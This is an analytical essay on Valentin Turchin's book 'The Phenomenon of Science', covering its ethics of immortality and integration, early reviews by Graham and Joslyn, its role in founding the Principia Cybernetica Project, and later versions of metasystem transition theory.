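Formally, this argument avoids deriving values from facts, because the will to immortality provides the goal and the facts about evolution only show how to reach it. Turchin says that no knowledge or logic can force anyone to make this choice. Yet he calls a person who refuses it a "Philistine" who fails to fulfil the human function, like an animal without the instinct to reproduce. This treats one desire as natural and proper for human beings, which is what he criticized the theory of natural values for doing. His claim that nature gives people no goals also implies that it gives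 them no function to fulfil.

The link between lasting effects and constructive ones is also weak. If small acts can change history, harmful and careless acts can too. The blacksmith in the rhyme had a lasting effect because he did his job badly. It's also not obvious that a lasting effect would satisfy someone who wants to go on living. Turchin answers that a person's essence lies in unique creative acts, which can outlast the body. But a few pages later he still hopes, against the evidence, for some kind of resurrection, so perhaps this answer didn't fully satisfy him.

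Survival can't show that a teaching is good, because a teaching may survive through force or luck. Turchin doesn't consistently use survival as his standard. He describes ant society as absolutely stable but considers it a blind alley, and he would hardly call a tyranny good even if it lasted ten thousand years. His actual standard is continued creative development. People can reasonably choose that as a goal, but the survival of teachings can't show that they ought to.

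The practical consequences are unclear too. Turchin says most traditional values follow from his highest good, and that people should ruthlessly discard any that conflict with it. But he doesn't derive any particular value. For example, many people believe society should care for those who will never contribute to it, and he gives them no way to tell whether to keep this belief.

### Integration and freedom

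Turchin thinks that culture can develop only if people form ever larger and closer societies, but that all new ideas come from individuals. He therefore rejects both individualism and totalitarianism. Individualists see society as a way for people to live in peace and benefit themselves, and he objects that this gives life no higher meaning. In his view, individualism works only while religious traditions provide that meaning, and when they collapse, people turn to totalitarianism in protest.

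Turchin, a Soviet dissident, says totalitarianism is dangerous because it satisfies a real need for unity. But it suppresses individual creativity, so he thinks it must eventually decay. He describes a scientist in a totalitarian country whose curiosity fades whenever he comes near certain subjects. Other people react to the pressure by caring only about themselves, so totalitarianism also produces individualism.

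Turchin wants people to break this cycle by deliberately combining integration with freedom. He argues that this is possible because cells kept their biological functions when they joined into organisms. He sees the creative act of free will as the corresponding human function, so people should be able to keep it in an integrated society. The comparison doesn't help his case, because muscle and nerve cells, as he says earlier in the book, have lost abilities they would need to live alone, and a cell can't object to how the body uses it. He doesn't propose any institutions, such as independent courts, that could protect people from the society they belong to.

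Turchin expects that people will one day connect their nervous systems directly, and that a new level of control will form over the connected brains. People might remain separate minds under a controller they couldn't perceive, or merge into a single consciousness. He finds a merger more likely and more attractive, partly because the shared mind could in principle live forever.

He also demands guarantees that no level of control will ever be final. He fears the perfectly stable, perfectly happy societies in the novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley. To avoid them, he advises people to preserve as many alternatives as possible, so that they can go back if they make a mistake. A single merged consciousness would make this much harder, because it would leave no independent minds to try the alternatives. Turchin doesn't discuss this conflict. He wonders whether people alive now should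 find a way to make the desire for development permanent in their descendants. If they succeeded, later generations could never change that desire, and it would become a final level of control.

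## What did reviewers make of the book, and how did it become the founding text of the Principia Cybernetica Project?

Loren Graham's foreword was the first critical reading of the book to appear in print. Graham places Turchin among the many writers who tried to describe the evolution of the whole universe, including Herbert Spencer, Ernst Haeckel, Henri Bergson and Teilhard de Chardin. Some relied on a life force or on God, and Turchin rejects both. Others tried to reduce life to mechanics, which left no room for new levels of organization. Graham considers the book distinctive because it relies heavily on cybernetics and treats scientific ideas as products of the same evolution that produced animals. He expects some readers to object to putting ideas and animals under the same laws.

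Graham calls Turchin's debts to these writers "fragmentary and selective", but the debt to Teilhard is easy to see. At the end of chapter 4, Turchin quotes a passage in which Teilhard calls man the "axis and leading shoot of evolution". In the last chapter, Turchin calls science the leading shoot and the phenomenon of science "a part of the phenomenon of man". So Graham was almost certainly right that the book's title echoes Teilhard's. Turchin adopted the image but not Teilhard's belief that evolution was converging on God.

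Graham also doubted whether readers would understand two of Turchin's main terms. One was *predstavlenie*, a Russian word that covers both a sea animal's preferred temperature and a person's mental image. Turchin first wanted to use "notion" in English, but it seemed odd to say that an amoeba has a notion. The translator chose "representation", which Graham found too rudimentary for human thought. Graham saw a philosophical problem behind the linguistic one, because Turchin uses the same word for every stage of evolution yet says that new properties appear along the way. If the word always means the same thing, human ideas seem to be nothing more than nerve signals, but if its meaning changes, some of the continuity between animals and people is only verbal.

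Turchin has a partial answer, because he defines a representation by what an organism does with it. The sea animal and a person planning a house both compare a goal with the present situation. The definition works for goals, but it explains little about ideas that people consider without acting on them.

Graham thought "metasystem transition" was difficult because it depends on the philosophy of G. W. F. Hegel. Turchin thought classical logic describes the attributes of things but not the relations between them, so he turned to Hegel's idea that a change in quantity can become a change in quality. Graham traced Turchin's use of Hegel to his Soviet education, but added that most Marxists would reject the super-being.

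Hegel matters less to the argument than Graham suggests. Modern logic has described relations since the late nineteenth century, and in chapter 5 Turchin explains Hegel's law by a physical mechanism that a reader can accept without accepting any of Hegel's philosophy. When a liquid cools below its melting point, each molecule moves little enough to hold its neighbours in place, and order spreads from one molecule to the next.

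### Joslyn's review

Robert Colodny (1980) reviewed the book in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Cliff Joslyn's 1986 review in the *International Journal of General Systems* had more lasting consequences, because Joslyn went on to work with Turchin.

Joslyn calls *The Phenomenon of Science* and *The Inertia of Fear* "great works of systems science". He thinks *The Phenomenon of Science* may be the earliest grand evolutionary world view of the later twentieth century, and so the first to benefit from modern evolutionary theory. He says the metasystem transition is a simple concept, but that few writers had stated its unifying power so clearly or traced it through so much of evolution.

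He also tries to put the concept into mathematics. He starts with a set of at least four subsystems, such as A₀ = {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄}. After the transition they form at least two groups, for example:

A₊ = {{a₁, a₂}, {a₃, a₄}}

Mathematicians call this a partition because every member of the original set belongs to exactly one group. There are fewer groups than subsystems, and the groups form a new level above them.

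The formula captures the grouping but leaves out the control. Sorting four playing cards into two red and two black makes a partition, but nothing controls the cards. The formula also conflicts with Turchin's law of branching growth. Joslyn expresses that law by adding up the sizes of the groups and saying that the total rises after the transition. But the groups in a partition of A₀ together always have as many members as A₀, so the total can't rise. He would have needed a set that gains members over time and some way to represent the controller.

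Joslyn's criticisms are more useful than his formula. He complains that Turchin writes as if nature had purposes, for example when he calls the control of movement "nature's next task". Joslyn hoped this was due to the translation and to Turchin's writing for general readers. It does little harm in the early chapters, because Turchin explains there how changes come about by trial and error. But in the last chapter, Turchin writes of a "majestic general plan" and predicts that teachings opposed to it will perish. He does add that the plan, like other laws of nature, only makes some outcomes likelier and rules others out. Yet he also wants people to contribute to it, and nobody can contribute to a law such as the conservation of energy. The objection therefore holds against his ethics, because his argument there relies partly on the language of purpose.

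Joslyn is mostly wrong to say that Turchin neglects information theory, mentions information only in passing and never mentions entropy. Turchin gives information a section of its own in chapter 1. Suppose that system A puts system B into one of N equally likely states. The larger N is, the less likely it is that B reached that state by chance, so a measure of A's influence should grow with N. Turchin uses the logarithm:

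I = log N

Turchin chooses the logarithm because it lets amounts of information be added. If B has two independent parts, with N₁ and N₂ possible states, then log(N₁N₂) = log N₁ + log N₂. When all the states are equally likely, log N is also called entropy in information theory, though Turchin doesn't use the word there. He uses it in chapter 14, where he gives the law of increasing entropy as an example of a law that forbids things.

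Turchin also applies these ideas to a wire 100 kilometres long, with a station every kilometre to boost the signal. Each kilometre adds a typical error of 0.1 volt. If the voltage itself carries the message, the error at the far end is typically about 1 volt, as large as the strongest signal. If each station instead rounds the voltage to 0 or 1 volt, the chance of an error in a message of the same precision is only about 1 in 10,000. Turchin argues that complex nervous systems benefit in the same way from cells that are either active or at rest.

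Joslyn makes the better criticism that Turchin never worked out formulas for the entropy of the whole system, its parts and its environment. Turchin says that a metasystem transition makes something variable that used to be fixed, and information theory could measure that change. For instance, an animal with one inborn response to a whistle has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of freedom, while an animal that could learn any one of eight equally likely responses has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With the formulas Joslyn wanted, a critic could have checked whether a supposed transition had added any freedom.

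Joslyn also finds little explanation of branching growth. Turchin does explain, very briefly, that extra copies become useful once something can control them. Turchin, Heylighen and Joslyn later gave a fuller explanation in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* (1993). They argue that a controller with many varied parts gains more from being improved, and an improved controller can manage more parts. The two changes speed each other up until the system settles at a new equilibrium. This explains why the growth happens, but it can't predict where growth will stop because it leaves out the resources that extra parts need, such as the additional food for a larger brain.

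The objection about culture is more serious. If culture is the control of thinking, thinking beings should have existed before culture did. Joslyn thinks it much more likely that mind and culture arose together, and suggests that other primates may have a rudimentary culture because they pass on learned behaviour. Turchin himself says that toolmaking developed in parallel with the human body and mind over hundreds of thousands of years. He could reply that a controller starts to form early, while it has few parts to control, and that both levels then develop together. But some thinking must still have come first, and in chapter 4 Turchin says that the brain had to change before human society could form. His main evidence is ants, whose societies formed without such brains and stopped developing. That shows at most that a society needs thinking members to keep developing.

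Joslyn's account of *The Inertia of Fear* also supplies something missing from the earlier book, a proposal for political institutions. Turchin wanted government to rest on close personal relationships. People would form groups of about ten, in which everyone knew everyone else well, and each group would choose one member by consensus to sit in a group at the next level. Members could recall a representative at any time. For a population N and groups of size v, Joslyn gives the number of levels as:

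d = log N / log v

With five billion people and groups of ten, d, the number of levels, is about 9.7. A president of the world would belong to a group at every level and have nine close relationships in each, or about 87 in total. Joslyn reports that the most a person can maintain is somewhere below 100, so the president would be close to the limit.

### From the review to the project

According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project*, Turchin and Joslyn came into contact in 1987, the year after the review. Turchin wanted to build a complete philosophical system with many authors. Joslyn suggested writing it as hypertext, a network of short linked texts that contributors could revise by computer. They founded the Principia Cybernetica Project, and in autumn 1989 Joslyn announced it on an electronic mailing list for cyberneticists, where he posted a proposal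 and the Cybernetic Manifesto. In an introduction that December, Joslyn and Turchin (1989) said they hoped to unify a fragmented field by agreeing on the meaning of its terms.

Heylighen, who had been developing a very similar philosophy, sent detailed comments and became the third editor in spring 1990. That year the journal *Kybernetes* published the first part of the Manifesto as Turchin and Joslyn's *The Cybernetic Manifesto (Part I)* (1990). In July 1993 the project opened a web server at the Free University of Brussels. The editors say it was the first in Belgium.

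### The Manifesto compared with the book

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1989) has 21 numbered points. The table groups them by subject.

| Points | *The Phenomenon of Science* | Cybernetic Manifesto | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: philosophy and knowledge | Knowledge is a model of reality in the brain | Knowledge is a model that generates predictions, in any cybernetic system | Sharpened |
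| 3: freedom | Natural laws leave several outcomes possible | Freedom belongs to all things, and a "will" chooses between outcomes | Extended |
| 4: God | No role for God | God is the highest level of control in the universe | Added |
| 5–6: metasystem transition | Copies join under a controller that forms by trial and error | Systems join and a new level of control emerges | Loosened |
| 7–9: thought, language and society | Control of associating; language extends the brain | The same, often in similar words | Kept |
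| 10: world politics | Ever larger and closer societies | A world government and protection of the ecosystem | Added |
| 11, 18–19: joined nervous systems | Probably a single shared mind | Super-beings made up of a small part of humanity | Changed |
| 12–14, 20: values | The will to immortality leads to creative work | The same | Kept |
| 15–17: personal survival | Evolution doesn't require it | Evolution requires it | Reversed |
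| 21: integration and freedom | A closer society must preserve free creative acts | The same | Kept |

Turchin and Joslyn add that a metasystem transition always needs a cause from outside, "from above". This is hard to reconcile with the book, in which random trials and selection are enough. If "above" means only selection by the environment, the phrase adds nothing. They also count the formation of self-copying molecules as a transition. Turchin had treated these molecules as a starting point in the book, but Joslyn had argued in his review that the origin of life should count. Joslyn did not keep to his own standard on purposive language, because he and Turchin write that "nature creates by experimenting on genes".

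The Manifesto differs most from the book on death. At the end of the book, Turchin says that evolution has no need to resurrect anyone and that people are "not worth resurrection", although he keeps a faint hope. In the Manifesto, he and Joslyn call the loss of a human brain an "evolutionary absurdity". They reason that nature had to destroy old bodies to test new genes, but that the brain now produces the new ideas itself. They overlook that death can also help a culture change its ideas, since new generations aren't yet committed to the old ones and immortal thinkers might hold on to theirs.

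The project took its theory of evolution and its ethics from the book, but the Manifesto leaves out most of what Turchin wrote about science. Its 21 points include neither metascience nor the book's long history of logic and mathematics.

The Manifesto also caused a heated debate on the mailing list, which Heylighen and Joslyn describe in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Criticisms of Principia Cybernetica* (1993). Joseph Goguen, the most outspoken critic, saw words such as "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as signs of a dangerous, totalitarian ideology. Turchin and Joslyn replied that they used these words in a technical sense and that a metasystem transition increases a system's freedom.

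That reply doesn't settle the matter. By the Manifesto's definition, a will controls a system when its choices limit that system's freedom. A transition may therefore give the whole more freedom but leave its parts with less, which is what worries a critic of totalitarianism. The authors had also predicted that people who stayed out of the super-beings would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with those who joined. They insisted that nobody should be forced to join, but a free choice means less if the people who refuse lose all influence.

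Goguen also objected to the project's search for consensus, because he thought no viewpoint should have special status. Heylighen and Joslyn answered that new ideas come from confronting different opinions, and that contributors could record disagreements in the network. Others, including the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, welcomed the project.

The Russian text, Turchin and Joslyn's *Кибернетический манифест*, has 20 points because it drops the one about God. The file is headed "Appendix" and links to the website of ETS, so it probably accompanied the Russian edition of the book. Turchin and Joslyn now say that pluralism is necessary for evolution, and they hope that people will try several kinds of super-being. People would live ordinary lives before accepting or refusing integration. They also partly concede Joslyn's old objection about culture, changing the English claim that human intelligence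 "precipitated" the integration of people into societies to say that the two are "closely connected". But they are harsher about those who refuse integration, saying that such people can only "supply material" for the super-beings.

### The web edition

By 1997 the book was out of print, and An Vranckx and Heylighen scanned it for the project's website. Principia Cybernetica Web's *PCP-news digest 1996-98* reports its publication there at the end of that year. On 5 December the server's hard disk failed, and the latest backup was six months old. Two readers happened to have downloaded the entire site within the previous two weeks, so the editors could restore it.

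Heylighen particularly recommends the book to people who want to understand the project's basic ideas. On Principia Cybernetica Web he pairs it with *The Macroscope*, by the French systems theorist Joël de Rosnay. De Rosnay uses cybernetics to describe the world as it is now, whereas Turchin uses it to explain how the world developed. Turchin's book suits newcomers because it starts with simple animals and builds up its concepts from there, though the project's editors later changed their version of its central concept.

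### Later versions of the metasystem transition

The project's editors agreed on a new definition of control in 1996. In the newsletter for mid-1997, they described control as "constrained variation". They were then discussing whether to extend the sequence of transitions down to physics, using the formula "classical mechanics = control of quantum non-locality". Quantum states need a mathematical space of infinitely many dimensions, while everyday objects move in three. The editors proposed that this reduction in dimensions was itself a metasystem transition.

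In the book, a controller gathers information and sends orders, but nothing in that example does either. If every limit on variation is a form of control, then every law of physics is a controller, and finding a controller is no longer very informative. The project's summary, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Metasystem Transition Theory*, describes a metasystem transition as "the process by which control emerges in evolutionary systems". In that summary, the editors use the concept to reconstruct all of history since the Big Bang.

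The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry presented a similar theory in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They described a series of steps in which, typically, things that could once reproduce independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Both their list and Turchin's include the formation of multicellular organisms and of human societies with language. But most of Turchin's sequence, from movement to thinking, takes place within a single organism, where no independent reproducers join together. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also count ant colonies with sterile workers as a major transition, while Turchin considers them a blind alley.

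Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also ask why selection among the parts doesn't destroy the whole. A cell that multiplies at the expense of its neighbours can kill the body, as cancer does, so an organism needs some way to limit such conflicts. Turchin hardly considers the problem, which makes the social integration he hopes for look easier to achieve than it is.

Cadell Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, treats the two concepts as equivalent. His paper is a genuine use of Turchin's argument, because he applies it to a new question and draws conclusions from it. He divides human history into three transitions:

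| New organization | Source of energy | Medium of information |
|---|---|---|
| bands and tribes | hunting | language |
| chiefdoms and kingdoms | farming | writing |
| nation-states | fossil fuels | printing |

The groups grew at each step. Great apes live in groups of at most about 50, bands and tribes typically have 100 to 250 members, and the largest farming empires had up to 100 million. Last suggests that the internet and renewable energy could support a fourth, global level.

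Last's scheme fits part of Turchin's original definition well, because several similar groups do join under a new authority. The link with information is weaker. Last says that writing stabilized all the farming societies, but one of his examples, the Inca empire, kept its records on knotted cords and had no writing in the usual sense. If knotted cords count as writing, the rule becomes much easier to satisfy.

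The 2014 conference abstract *Information-Energy Metasystem Model* combines Turchin's theory with Peter Corning's work on control information. Its author wants to use the combined model to redirect human institutions towards economic equality and a stable environment.

Members of the project also took up Turchin's comparison between language and a nervous system. In 1996 they started a study group on the "global brain", the idea that computer networks could become the nervous system of a human superorganism. The group included Turchin, Heylighen, de Rosnay and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In an essay from around 2000, *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, Goertzel was more interested in the website as a way for people to move together "toward philosophical truth".

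The project also still has admirers. A November 2025 blog post, *Principia Cybernetica Project*, describes it as an important ancestor of a philosophy called Axio and praises it for combining cybernetics and evolution in hypertext before wikis existed. The post admires the project's ambition and use of the web but, unlike Last's paper, doesn't test Turchin's account of evolution.
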